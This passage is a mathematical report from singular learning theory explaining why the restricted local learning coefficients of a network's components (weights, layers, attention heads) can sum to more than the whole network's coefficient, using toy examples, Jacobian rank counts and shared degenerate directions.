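# Why the Local Learning Coefficients of a Network's Components Need Not Sum to the Whole

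## What a local learning coefficient measures, for a network and for one component

The local learning coefficient measures how complex a trained neural network is. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different parameter settings describe the data equally well. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted Watanabe's quantity to a single trained network. Researchers have since measured it for parts of a network, such as one layer or one of the attention heads that carry information from one word to another in a language model. The values for the parts generally do not add up to the value for the whole, and a network with two weights is enough to show why.

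### Volume near a minimum

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a number that measures how badly the network's outputs fit the data. If the network has d weights, each setting of them is a point w in d-dimensional space, and the loss L(w) is a height above that point. Ideally, training ends at a local minimum w*, a point with no lower loss nearby. The Hessian at w* is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes the loss's curvature there. The minimum is non-degenerate if this curvature is positive in every direction.

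The number of weights is a poor guide to complexity. Engineers can often delete many of a network's weights, or train a smaller network to imitate it, at little cost in performance. Lau and colleagues take such results to mean that the information a network has captured is in some sense decoupled from its parameter count. Their alternative is to ask how much room there is around the minimum. Take a small ball around w* in which no point has lower loss than w* itself, choose a tolerance ε, and let V(ε) be the volume of those points in the ball whose loss exceeds L(w*) by less than ε. As ε shrinks, the volume follows a law that goes back to Watanabe:

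V(ε) ~ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) as ε → 0.

Here c is a positive constant. The exponent λ, which is always a positive rational number, is the local learning coefficient, and the positive integer m is its multiplicity. The coefficient λ mainly determines how fast the volume shrinks; the multiplicity only adds a logarithmic correction, which disappears when m = 1. A lower λ means the volume shrinks more slowly, so more settings near w* do almost as well as w*. The minimum is then more degenerate, and the network is simpler in this sense.

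Near a non-degenerate minimum w*, the loss is approximately a quadratic bowl with curvatures h₁, …, h_d along its principal axes. The points with excess loss below ε fill an ellipsoid with half-axes of length √(2ε/h₁), …, √(2ε/h_d). Its volume is proportional to the product of these lengths, and hence to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The curvatures affect only the constant c. Unlike the usual measures of how "flat" a minimum is, λ is therefore the same for a steep bowl and a shallow one.

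Each weight in this calculation contributes a factor of √ε, which adds 1/2 to the exponent. If one weight has no effect on the loss, the low-loss region extends along that weight for the full width of the ball, however small ε becomes. That weight's factor of √ε drops out, and λ falls by 1/2, to (d − 1)/2. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-weight example in which λ is 1 when the loss is an elliptical bowl and 1/2 when one weight is free. If r weights matter and the other d − r are free, λ is r/2, provided the loss grows quadratically in the r weights that matter.

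That last condition matters. If some weights can vary freely without changing the loss while d₁ others stay fixed, a theorem of Watanabe's, cited in Kurumadani's *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024), guarantees only that λ is at most d₁/2. Kurumadani gives the example of a statistical model with three parameters, one of them free. The bound is 1, but λ is 3/4, because the loss grows with the square of one remaining parameter, which contributes 1/2, and with the fourth power of the other, which contributes 1/4.

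Counting the directions in which the Hessian is positive does not work either. *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks* points out that this count can be zero even when the loss varies. One example is the loss a²b² at the origin, where all second derivatives vanish. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, works out how its volume scales. The region where the loss is below ε is a neighbourhood of the two axes, and its area within the square where a and b run from −1 to 1 is exactly 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). So λ = 1/2, and the logarithm makes the multiplicity 2.

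### The reading in bits

The exponent also has a meaning in terms of information. To pick out the low-loss region within the ball, one needs about −log₂(V(ε)/V₀) bits, where V₀ is the volume of the ball. Halving the tolerance raises this cost by

−log₂( V(ε/2) / V(ε) ),

which tends to λ as ε goes to zero. (The logarithmic correction cancels in the limit, whatever the multiplicity.) Lau and colleagues accordingly read λ as the number of extra bits it takes to halve an error that is already small. A non-degenerate minimum with 100 weights costs 50 bits per halving, and every weight that turns out to be free saves half a bit.

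Urdshals and colleagues connect this with storing a network in fewer bits. They use a heuristic volume argument to estimate that keeping the excess loss below ε takes about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight. In Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, they found that checkpoints with a higher estimated coefficient tolerated less rounding of their weights, and the relation was nearly linear over a large part of training (R² = 0.98). They had to estimate λ by sampling, since nobody knows its true value for models of this kind. Still, the agreement is some evidence that λ reflects how many bits it takes to store a network.

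The bits describe how hard it is to specify weights for a given architecture, not how hard the task is. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with a one-weight model that outputs w⁸ f₁(x) + (1 − w⁸) f₂(x), where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model computes f₁, and 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes f₂. The lookup table is the more complicated function by ordinary standards, yet it has the lower coefficient in this model. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that the example is contrived, but it shows that λ does not measure a function's complexity independently of the architecture.

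The word "learning" in the name comes from the Bayesian theory, in which λ replaces d/2 in the penalty for a model's complexity. In that theory, the expected error on new data from the same source is λ/n to leading order, where n is the number of training examples. Levine stresses that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, and that its relevance to the solutions gradient descent finds is an open question. The definition by volume doesn't depend on the answer, but it does require w* to be a minimum. At a saddle point the loss decreases in some directions, so the volume of points with loss below L(w*) + ε does not shrink to zero as ε does.

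### Freezing everything but one component

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, carry the definition over to a component, meaning any chosen set of weights: a layer, a matrix, an attention head. They write the space of all weights as a product U × V, where V holds the weights of the component and U holds all the others. (This V is a space, and has nothing to do with the volume V(ε).) The trained point splits in the same way, as w* = (u*, v*). They then freeze the other weights at u* and measure volume in V alone:

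vol(ε) = the volume of all v near v* with L(u*, v) − L(u*, v*) < ε.

The exponent of this volume is their weight-refined local learning coefficient, or restricted value for short:

λ(w*; V) = −lim log₂( vol(ε/2) / vol(ε) ) as ε → 0.

When V contains all the weights, this is the ordinary coefficient of the whole model. Wang and colleagues' definition also allows the data set to change, but the rest of this report uses a single loss.

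Geometrically, the restricted value measures a slice through the low-loss region, with the other weights fixed at their trained setting, u*. A setting v belongs to the slice only if it gives low loss when combined with u*. There may be many other settings of v that would work equally well after a compensating change in U. The slice leaves these out, though a projection of the region onto the component's weights would include them.

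The definition needs v* to be a minimum within the slice. If w* is a minimum for the whole network, this holds automatically for every component, since each slice contains only points that are also in the whole neighbourhood. But every component can be at a minimum when the whole network is not. Take the loss a² + b² − 4ab at the origin. With b frozen at 0 the loss is a², which has a minimum there with restricted value 1/2, and the same is true for b with a frozen at 0. But along the line a = b the loss is −2a², so the origin is a saddle and the whole-model value does not exist. This can happen in practice because researchers often take these measurements during training, when, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, the weights are unlikely to be at a minimum.

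Researchers want coefficients for single components because the network's total doesn't show where its complexity lies. Wang and colleagues track the coefficients of individual attention heads through training to find out which heads develop in response to which patterns in the data. They hope these curves may eventually replace detailed analysis of each head by hand.

Suppose, then, that components C₁, …, C_k partition the weights, so that every weight belongs to exactly one of them. The gap is the sum of the restricted values minus the whole-model value:

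gap = λ(w*; C₁) + … + λ(w*; C_k) − λ(w*).

A positive gap means that the components' values add up to more than the whole-model value. The gap can also be zero or negative. It is always zero at a non-degenerate minimum, because the loss curves upward in every direction of every slice. A component with d_i weights then has restricted value d_i/2, and these add up to the whole-model value, d/2. A weight with no effect on the loss leaves the gap unchanged, because it lowers both its own component's value and the whole-model value by 1/2.

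### Two weights that multiply

Consider a network that multiplies its input x by a weight a and the result by a second weight b, so that its output is abx. The correct output is x. If the inputs have mean square 1, the mean squared error is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)².

Training has arrived at a = b = 1, where the loss is zero. Each weight is a component by itself.

If b is frozen at 1, the loss becomes (a − 1)², which is below ε when a lies within √ε of 1. This interval has length 2√ε, so the restricted learning coefficient of a is 1/2. The loss is symmetric in a and b, so the restricted learning coefficient of b is also 1/2.

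Now let both weights vary. The loss is below ε when ab lies within √ε of 1. For a given a, this leaves b an interval from (1 − √ε)/a to (1 + √ε)/a, of length 2√ε/a. Adding up these lengths for a between 1/2 and 2 gives an area of

2√ε ∫ da/a = 2√ε log 4 ≈ 2.77 √ε.

Using a small ball around (1, 1), as the definition requires, would change the constant but not the exponent. The whole-model value is therefore 1/2, with multiplicity 1. The restricted values sum to 1, which is 1/2 more than the whole-model value.

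This happens because the settings with zero loss form a curve, b = 1/a. Raising a while lowering b to match keeps the loss at zero, and this freedom lowers the whole-model value by 1/2. Each slice meets the curve only at (1, 1), so the freedom does not affect either restricted value. For example, with a tolerance of 0.01 and b frozen at 1, a has to stay between 0.9 and 1.1, yet a = 2 with b = 0.5 has no loss at all. Halving the loss takes half a bit if only one of a and b may move, and still only half a bit if both may, since only the product ab has to be specified. Adding the two restricted values counts the product twice.

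The Hessian at (1, 1), whose four entries all equal 2, shows much the same thing. Its diagonal entries are the curvatures in the two slices, and both are positive, so each weight on its own looks fully determined. But the full matrix gives curvature 4 when a and b rise by the same amount, and curvature 0 when one rises as the other falls by the same amount.

The area calculation gives λ = 1/2, even though the loss along the straight line a = 1 + t, b = 1 − t is t⁴. A fourth power usually contributes 1/4, but adding that here would give the wrong value, 3/4. The line is only tangent to the curve b = 1/a, and the loss is exactly zero along that curve.

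*A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities* (Graziani, 2026) gives a general result that covers this case, for networks whose outputs are polynomials in their weights. Let k be the largest rank attained by the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the matrix has rank k at every setting of the weights that produces the target, then λ = k/2 and the multiplicity is 1. For the output abx, the rank is 1 wherever the product ab is not zero, which again gives λ = 1/2. The paper also treats the output b·aʳ·xʳ with r at least 2, and finds λ = 1/2 for every nonzero target. As with abx, changing either weight alone changes the output to first order, so each restricted value is 1/2 and the gap is 1/2.

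The gap between the whole-model value and the sum of the component values depends on what counts as a component. Near (1, 1), the same network can be described by p = ab and q = a instead of a and b. Lau and colleagues prove that a smooth, invertible change of variables like this one does not change the whole-model value. Here the loss becomes (p − 1)², and λ is still 1/2. The restricted value of p is 1/2, and that of q is 0 because q does not affect the loss when p is fixed. These sum to 1/2, so there is no gap in these coordinates.

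## Choosing the components and counting the directions they share

The gap is defined for a partition of the weights, but the components that researchers measure often do not form one. Wang and colleagues measured the sixteen attention heads of a small language model with about 3 million weights, most of which lie outside the heads. The model represents each of its 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) by a vector of 256 numbers, so the table of these vectors, the embedding, has 1.28 million weights. The matrix that turns vectors back into predictions has another 1.28 million. Other weights encode positions in the text or belong to layer normalisation, which rescales the activations between layers. Subtracting the whole-model value from the sum of the sixteen head values would mix the effect of the directions that heads share with the missing contribution of all the other weights, and that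 missing contribution alone could make the result negative.

One way to repair such a list is to add a component that holds every weight outside the heads. The other is to keep those weights frozen throughout and compare the sixteen head values with the restricted value of all the heads together. The two results can differ because the second comparison leaves out any direction that a head shares with the embedding.

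A list of components can also include the same weights twice, for instance when it has both an attention head and the layer that contains it. For the loss a² + b² at the origin, the components {a, b} and {a} have restricted values 1 and 1/2. Their sum exceeds the whole-model value by 1/2 because a is in both components, even though a and b share no direction.

Even among proper partitions, the gap depends on how finely one divides the network. Suppose that C₁ and C₂ are two components of a partition, and merge them into a single component D. Every other restricted value stays the same, and so does the whole-model value. Hence

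gap before merging = gap after merging + [λ(w*; C₁) + λ(w*; C₂) − λ(w*; D)].

The bracket is the gap inside D, calculated as if D were the whole network and the remaining weights were constants. Merging removes exactly this part. Take a network that multiplies its input by three weights in turn, with loss (abc − 1)² at a = b = c = 1. Each weight has restricted value 1/2. The whole-model value is also 1/2, since only the product matters, so the gap is 1. If a and b form one component, that component has the loss (ab − 1)² and the value 1/2, and the gap falls to 1/2. Raising a while lowering b now changes only one component, though raising a while lowering c still changes two. With all three weights in one component the gap is zero, as it is for any network treated as a single component.

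### When the values add exactly

Write K(w) for the excess loss L(w) − L(w*). Suppose that the weights split into two components u and v, and that the excess loss is a sum K₁(u) + K₂(v), where each term is zero at the trained weights and not negative nearby. Then the values add. The proof replaces the volume V(ε) by an integral over a small neighbourhood of w*,

Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK(w)) dw.

The integrand is close to 1 where K is well below 1/n and close to 0 where K is well above it, so Z(n) behaves like V(1/n). More precisely, if the volume has exponent λ and multiplicity m, then Z(n) is asymptotically a constant times n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1). When K is a sum, the exponential is a product, and the integral factorises:

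Z(n) = ∫ exp(−nK₁(u)) du × ∫ exp(−nK₂(v)) dv.

The first factor decays as n^(−λ₁) (log n)^(m₁−1) and the second as n^(−λ₂) (log n)^(m₂−1). Multiplying them gives λ = λ₁ + λ₂ and m = m₁ + m₂ − 1. Lin (2010) proves the rule this way in *Ideal-Theoretic Strategies for Asymptotic Approximation of Marginal Likelihood Integrals*. The gap is zero because λ₁ and λ₂ are also the restricted values. Freezing v at its trained setting makes K₂ zero and leaves K₁(u) as the loss of the slice, and the same argument applies to λ₂ with u frozen.

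The argument also holds when the minimum is not smooth. For the loss a²b² + c²d² at the origin, the components {a, b} and {c, d} each have a local learning coefficient of 1/2 with multiplicity 2, and the whole has a coefficient of 1 with multiplicity 3.

The other case of exact addition is a non-degenerate minimum, where the components may interact. One example is the loss a² + ab + b² at the origin. Freezing either weight at 0 leaves the square of the other, so each restricted value is 1/2. With both weights free, the region where the loss is below ε is an ellipse of area 2πε/√3. Without the cross term, it would be a disc of area πε. The interaction changes the constant but leaves the exponent of ε at 1, the sum of the restricted values.

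A stronger interaction does not change the exponent either. For a² + 2κab + b² with κ between −1 and 1, the area is πε/√(1 − κ²). The square root comes from the determinant of the Hessian, which does not affect λ. As κ approaches 1, the area grows without bound at any fixed ε, but it remains proportional to ε. The exponent changes only at κ = 1, where the loss becomes (a + b)² and is zero along the line a = −b. The whole-model value then drops to 1/2, while the restricted values stay at 1/2 each. So an interaction causes a gap only if it makes some joint change of weights exactly degenerate.

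The restricted values add whenever the excess loss lies between two positive constant multiples of some K₁(u) + K₂(v), and both cases meet this condition. This follows from Lin's result that two losses have the same λ and multiplicity if each is at most a constant multiple of the other, because the same bounds hold in each slice. For example, a² + ab + b² lies between ½(a² + b²) and (3/2)(a² + b²), so it has the same λ as a² + b², which has no interaction term. A zero gap is therefore not evidence that two components work independently.

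The sharp change at κ = 1 belongs to the limit of vanishing ε. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose to stop short of that limit and to use the slope at a chosen tolerance,

λ(ε) = ε · d log V(ε) / dε.

With κ = 0.9999 and a ball of radius 1, a tolerance of 0.01 lets the weights move all the way across the ball along a = −b. The volume then shrinks roughly as √ε, and λ(ε) is close to 1/2. At a tolerance of one millionth, the region is a complete ellipse inside the ball, and λ(ε) is 1. The restricted values are each 1/2 at both tolerances, so at the coarser one their sum exceeds the whole by about 1/2, although the exact gap is zero. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of tolerance as an open problem and suggest basing it on the question being studied, for example by using how much the loss varies between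 training runs.

### Half the rank of the Jacobian

At a smooth minimum, we can calculate the gap with linear algebra. Let f(w) be the vector of the network's outputs on all n training examples, y the vector of targets, and ‖f(w) − y‖²/n the loss. We assume for now that the trained network fits the targets exactly, so f(w*) = y. For a network that does not, Bushnaq and colleagues define a "behavioural loss", which replaces y with the trained network's own outputs f(w*), making the trained weights a global minimum. The coefficient of this loss is at least as high as that of the original loss, because matching every output is stricter than matching the average performance.

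The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of f at w*, with one row for each output value and one column for each weight. A small change δ in the weights changes the outputs by about Jδ and raises the loss by about ‖Jδ‖²/n. The degenerate directions are thus the solutions of Jδ = 0, which form the kernel of J.

As in Graziani's result for polynomial networks, λ = r/2 if J has the same rank r at every setting of the weights near w*. The proof rests on the constant rank theorem of calculus. By that theorem one can choose new coordinates x₁, …, x_d for the weights, and new coordinates for the outputs, in which the network is the map

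(x₁, …, x_d) → (x₁, …, x_r, 0, …, 0).

Changing the coordinates of the outputs stretches or shrinks small distances only by bounded factors, so the loss lies between two constant multiples of x₁² + … + x_r². Keeping the loss below ε therefore confines x₁, …, x_r to a ball of radius proportional to √ε and leaves the other coordinates free. The volume of the settings with loss below ε is then proportional to ε^(r/2). Changing the coordinates of the weights does not affect the exponent, so the result follows.

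The same proof applies when every weight outside component C is frozen. The outputs then depend only on the weights in C, and the Jacobian of this smaller map is J_C, the columns of J that belong to C. If the rank of J_C stays constant as the weights in C vary near their trained values, then λ(w*; C) = rank(J_C)/2.

The first condition does not guarantee the second. Suppose the output is a² + b, the target is 0, and the trained weights are a = b = 0. The Jacobian (2a, 1) has rank 1 everywhere, so the whole-model value is 1/2. Component b has loss b² and value 1/2. Component a has loss a⁴ and value 1/4, although its Jacobian column is zero at the trained weights and half its rank is therefore 0. The gap is 1/4, but counting ranks at the trained weights would give 0.

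A constant rank along the settings with zero loss is not enough either. Kurumadani's three-parameter model is an example. It describes the number of heads in two tosses of one coin, which is picked from a pair. The parameters θ₁ and θ₂ give the bias of each coin, and τ gives the odds of picking one or the other. If the data come from a fair coin, every τ fits perfectly as long as θ₁ = θ₂ = 0. Along this line the derivatives with respect to θ₁ and θ₂ are proportional and the derivative with respect to τ is zero, so the rank is 1. But the rank rises to 2 at neighbouring settings where the two biases differ, and λ is 3/4, between the 1/2 and the 1 that those ranks would suggest.

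The rank of J can rise near a given point but cannot fall. Graziani assumes that the rank is the largest possible because it is then constant nearby. This condition holds automatically when a network has so many weights that the rank of J equals the number of entries of f(w).

### From ranks to shared directions

Assume both conditions, the second for every component of the partition. Then

gap = ½ [ Σ rank(J_C) − rank(J) ],

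where the sum runs over the components. A matrix's rank is its number of columns minus the dimension of its kernel. The components' columns together are the columns of J, so the column counts cancel:

gap = ½ [ dim ker(J) − Σ dim ker(J_C) ].

If we leave all other weights unchanged, a direction in the kernel of J_C also lies in the kernel of J. Directions from different components involve different weights, so they are linearly independent, and together they span a subspace of ker(J) of dimension Σ dim ker(J_C). This subspace contains every degenerate direction that we can build from degenerate directions inside single components. The remaining dim ker(J) − Σ dim ker(J_C) independent directions are the shared directions, and the gap is half their number.

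The gap is therefore never negative at such a minimum. This argument does not apply at the origin of a²b², where two lines of zero loss cross and the rank of J is not constant. The whole-model value is also at least the largest restricted value, because the rank of J is at least the rank of any group of its columns. So the whole-model value lies between the largest restricted value and the sum of all the restricted values.

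For two components the count has another form. The column space of J_C is the set of output changes that component C can produce, to first order, by itself. Since rank(J) equals rank(J₁) + rank(J₂) minus the dimension of the overlap of the two column spaces,

gap = ½ dim( col(J₁) ∩ col(J₂) ).

Either component can make any output change in the overlap, so a change in the second component can cancel the effect of a change in the first and leave the outputs as they were. In the network with output abx, both weights scale the output, so the overlap has dimension 1 and the gap is 1/2.

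With three or more components, adding up the overlaps of all pairs does not generally give the gap. Suppose each of three components is a single weight, and their columns in J are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). No two columns are proportional, so every pairwise overlap is zero. But raising the first two weights and lowering the third by the same amount leaves both outputs unchanged. The components' ranks sum to 3 and J has rank 2, so the gap is half the difference, or 1/2. A correct method adds the components one at a time and finds the dimension of the overlap between each new column space and the span of all the earlier ones. The gap is half the sum of these dimensions, whatever order the components are added in.

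The gap is zero exactly when the column spaces are independent, meaning that no component can produce a nonzero output change that the others together could cancel. The column spaces need not be perpendicular: for the loss a² + ab + b², the two columns are 60 degrees apart and the gap is still zero.

Large networks with little data can be far from this condition. Suppose that a ten-layer network with one output fits 100 examples exactly, and that each layer alone could produce any small change in the 100 outputs. Then J and every J_C have rank 100, so each layer has a restricted value of 50, and the ten values sum to 500. The whole-model value is also 50, so the gap is 450, which corresponds to 900 shared directions.

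The same can happen with unlimited data if the functions a network can compute have few degrees of freedom. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the rank formula to networks whose hidden neurons square their inputs. Such a network outputs a quadratic function xᵀQx + 2rᵀx + s, and the weights affect the loss only through the coefficients Q, r and s. If there are at least as many neurons as inputs, and small changes in the weights can move the coefficients in every direction, λ is half the number of independent coefficients. With ten inputs there are 55 + 10 + 1 = 66 independent coefficients, so λ = 33. Given at least 66 neurons with weights in general position, the output weights alone can move the coefficients in every direction, and so can the hidden weights alone. Each layer therefore has a restricted value of 33, and their sum is twice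 the whole-model value.

### A check with five weights

A network that is linear in its weights satisfies both rank conditions, because its Jacobian is the same everywhere. Let component A hold w₁, w₂ and w₃, and let component B hold w₄ and w₅. The Jacobian has three rows:

| | w₁ | w₂ | w₃ | w₄ | w₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| output 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| output 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| output 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

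The first three columns have rank 2, the last two have rank 2, and the whole matrix has rank 3. The formula gives a gap of ½(2 + 2 − 3) = 1/2.

The kernels give the same result. J has five columns and rank 3, so its kernel has dimension 2. Component A contributes one degenerate direction, (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), because its third column is the sum of the first two. Component B contributes none. We can take the remaining direction to be (0, 1, 0, −1, 1), which raises w₂ and w₅ and lowers w₄ by the same amount. It combines a change in A with a change in B, and either change alone would alter the outputs. The column spaces also overlap in one dimension, since A can change outputs 1 and 2, B can change outputs 2 and 3, and they share only output 2.

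We can also read the coefficients off the loss. With trained weights and targets at zero, and without the factor 1/n, the loss is

(w₁ + w₃)² + (w₂ + w₃ + w₄)² + (w₄ + w₅)².

The three brackets can vary independently, so the whole model's local learning coefficient is 3/2. Freezing B leaves (w₁ + w₃)² + (w₂ + w₃)², which has a coefficient of 1. Freezing A leaves w₄² + (w₄ + w₅)², which also has a coefficient of 1. The two sum to 2, which exceeds the whole model's coefficient by 1/2, as predicted.

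If we split A into {w₁, w₂} and {w₃}, the ranks become 2, 1 and 2, and the gap rises to 1. The direction (1, 1, −1, 0, 0), which lay inside A, is now shared by the two parts.

### Losses other than squared error

Many networks, including language models, train on a different loss. Let ℓ be the loss as a function of the outputs, and let G be its matrix of second derivatives at the trained outputs. If those outputs are themselves a minimum of ℓ, the first derivatives of ℓ vanish there, and the chain rule gives the Hessian

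H = JᵀGJ.

At a minimum G has no negative eigenvalues, so we can write it as SᵀS for some matrix S. Then H = AᵀA with A = SJ, and A takes over the role of J. Its columns belong to the same weights, so the partition carries over. The rank of H is the rank of A, and the rank of the diagonal block H_CC, which contains only the second derivatives with respect to weights in C, is the rank of A_C. The gap becomes

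gap = ½ [ Σ rank(H_CC) − rank(H) ].

If G is positive definite, so that every small change in the outputs raises the loss, A and J have the same ranks. The ranks can differ for a classifier that converts a list of scores into probabilities, because adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities. A component that can only shift all scores by the same amount has a nonzero J_C but a zero A_C, so its restricted value is 0.

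For such models it is simpler to take the predicted probabilities as the outputs. The excess loss is then a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Lin proves that if there are finitely many outcomes and none has true probability zero, then near the minimum this divergence lies between two constant multiples of the summed squared differences between predicted and true probabilities. The count for squared error therefore applies to the Jacobian of the probabilities.

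When the outputs are not at a minimum of ℓ, as for a network that cannot fit its targets, the Hessian H has an additional term from the curvature of f, and J no longer determines it. The formula in terms of H still holds as long as the minimum is smooth for the whole network and in each slice. Wang and colleagues explain in a footnote how λ depends on the rank of H. A change of variables turns the excess loss into a quadratic function of rank(H) variables plus a function of the remaining variables. By the addition rule, λ is rank(H)/2 plus the coefficient of the second function, so it is at least rank(H)/2. At a smooth minimum the second function is zero, and λ equals rank(H)/2. The same reasoning applies to each slice and its own block H_CC.

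The ranks are hard to determine for a real network, because its Hessian has many eigenvalues that are small but not zero. Wang and colleagues tried to track the Hessian's rank during the training of their language model by counting the eigenvalues above a threshold, but they found no clear break in the spectrum at which to set it. They tried a fixed threshold of 500, when the largest eigenvalue during training was about 5,000, and a threshold of 7 per cent of the largest eigenvalue at each step. The two thresholds produced different curves, and neither curve showed the stages of training that the local learning coefficient and other measures had shown. Wang and colleagues judged the results inconclusive and did not go on to individual components. A gap computed from ranks would be even more sensitive to the threshold, since it is a difference between counts that all depend on it. In practice,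 the formula is more useful for predicting a gap from a network's structure than for measuring one.

### Separate modules and the weights between them

Bushnaq and colleagues apply the addition of coefficients to networks made of distinct parts. They begin with two modules, M₁ and M₂, each of which reads its own part of the input and produces its own part of the output. The weights fall into three groups: those inside M₁, those inside M₂, and connecting weights, through which activations in one module could affect the other. While the connecting weights stay at 0, the behavioural loss is the sum of a term for M₁ and a term for M₂. Bushnaq and colleagues state that the number of degrees of freedom, which they define as the number of weights minus 2λ, is then the sum of the numbers for the two modules. They refer to a calculation without writing it out, but the result follows because the coefficients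 add, by Lin's factorisation, and so do the numbers of weights.

The connecting weights belong to the network even when their trained values are 0, and they can share directions with the modules. Suppose that M₁ outputs ax₁, that M₂ outputs bx₂ + cx₁, and that training has arrived at a = b = 1 and c = 0. The connecting weight is c. Suppose also that in the training data x₁ and x₂ are always equal, with mean square 1. The behavioural loss, summed over the two outputs, is

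(a − 1)² + (b + c − 1)².

With c held at 0, the values of the two modules add to the whole-model value, 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. With c free, the three components a, b and c each have the value 1/2, but the whole-model value is still 1. The gap is 1/2 because raising c while lowering b leaves the outputs unchanged. If x₁ and x₂ were not proportional, the columns for b and c would be independent and the gap would be zero. So two modules that do not interact can still belong to a network with a positive gap, and whether they do depends partly on the data.

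Bushnaq and colleagues say their argument does not bound what the connecting weights contribute. They present it as part of a case that modular networks tend to have lower learning coefficients, but they don't conclude that more modular networks reliably do, because the best non-modular solutions might have lower coefficients.

They next let M₂ read some activations v₁, …, v_m inside M₁. A change within M₁ that leaves M₁'s own loss the same may now affect M₂ by altering one of these activations. To rule this out, they add a penalty to the loss of M₁, equal to the mean squared change in v₁, …, v_m over the data. The coefficient of this constrained loss is at least as high as that of the unconstrained loss. They then state that, with the connecting weights frozen at their trained values, the network's coefficient is the sum of the coefficient of M₁'s constrained loss and the coefficient of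 M₂'s loss with its inputs from M₁ unchanged.

This does not always hold as an equality, and two weights that multiply are a counterexample. Suppose M₁ computes the activation ax, and M₂ takes it in through a connecting weight frozen at 1 and outputs abx, with a = b = 1 after training. The constrained loss of M₁ is (a − 1)² and the loss of M₂ is (b − 1)². Each has coefficient 1/2, so the sum is 1, but the true loss, (ab − 1)², has coefficient only 1/2. (Giving M₁ a separate output with its own weight would add 1/2 to both the sum and the true coefficient.) The sum is too large because the penalty raises the loss for every change in the activation, including those that M₂ can undo.

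The coefficient of the sum of the two losses is still an upper bound on the coefficient of the true loss. The error in M₂'s output is at most the error from its own weights plus a constant times the change in the activations it reads, so the true loss is at most a constant multiple of the sum of the two losses. By another of Lin's results, a loss that is smaller in this sense cannot have a higher coefficient. The restricted value of M₁ is also no higher than the coefficient of the constrained loss, because freezing M₂ penalises a change in the activations only if it reaches the output. When the rank conditions hold, the sum of the two modules' restricted values is therefore also an upper bound, and it is at least as tight.

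Bushnaq and colleagues also estimate how much the strength of a connection matters, which the exact coefficient ignores. At tolerance ε, they treat a connecting weight of size √ε or less as absent. A larger weight w, up to 1, removes a fraction 1 − 2 log w / log ε of the degrees of freedom that a weight of 1 would remove. At a tolerance of one millionth, a weight of 0.001 removes no degrees of freedom, and a weight of 0.1 removes two thirds as many as a weight of 1. The estimate assumes that connections impose independent constraints and that connections of equal strength remove about the same number of degrees of freedom. Bushnaq and colleagues expect complete independence to be rare and offer the formula as a starting guess.

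## Where layers, neurons and attention heads share directions

At a smooth minimum, the gap is half the number of shared directions, so predicting it requires finding the ways several components can change together without changing the outputs. Most of the known shared directions come from the architecture. Wherever a network multiplies one set of weights by another, a change in the first set can cancel a change in the second, as in the network with output abx. Matrices allow many more of these cancelling changes than single weights do.

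### Linear layers

A network of two linear layers with no nonlinearity between them turns an input x into W₂W₁x. If inputs and outputs have ten entries and the hidden layer has three, W₁ is a 3 × 10 matrix and W₂ is a 10 × 3 matrix, with 30 weights each. Suppose both matrices have rank 3 and the training inputs span all ten dimensions. With W₂ frozen, every change in W₁ alters the outputs, because W₂ sends no nonzero vector to zero. The first layer's restricted value is therefore 30/2 = 15. The second layer's is also 15, because the three hidden activations vary independently over the data.

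The outputs of the whole network depend only on the product W₂W₁, a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 3. *The Geometric Cost of Normalization* (Chun, 2026) restates a standard result that the m × d matrices of rank r form a smooth surface with (m − r)(d − r) fewer dimensions than the space of all m × d matrices. Here the surface has 100 − 7 × 7 = 51 dimensions. The whole model's local learning coefficient is half of that, 25.5, which is 4.5 less than the two layers' sum of 30.

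A gap of 4.5 means nine shared directions. They come from the replacement

W₁ → CW₁, W₂ → W₂C⁻¹,

which leaves the product unchanged for any invertible 3 × 3 matrix C. If C = I + X with X small, the two layers change by XW₁ and −W₂X to first order. The matrix X has nine entries, and no nonzero X leaves the outputs unchanged if only one of the layers moves.

There are no other degenerate directions. If the layers change by δ₁ and δ₂ and the product stays the same to first order, then W₂δ₁ + δ₂W₁ = 0. Since W₁ has rank 3, some matrix W₁⁺ satisfies W₁W₁⁺ = I, and multiplying on the right by it gives δ₂ = −W₂X with X = δ₁W₁⁺. Substituting this into the first equation gives W₂(δ₁ − XW₁) = 0, so δ₁ = XW₁.

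The size of C does not always indicate the size of the gap. If the widths are instead 3, 10, 3, again with both matrices of full rank, C has 100 entries, more than the network's 60 weights, but the gap is still 4.5. The product can be any 3 × 3 matrix, so the whole-model value is 9/2. Either layer alone can change the product in every direction, so each restricted value is also 9/2. Of the 51 degenerate directions, 21 change only W₁, in ways that W₂ sends to zero. Another 21 change only W₂, and the remaining nine are shared. In general, two linear layers of full rank share rank(W₁) × rank(W₂) directions, because the output changes that both layers can produce are exactly those of the form W₂XW₁.

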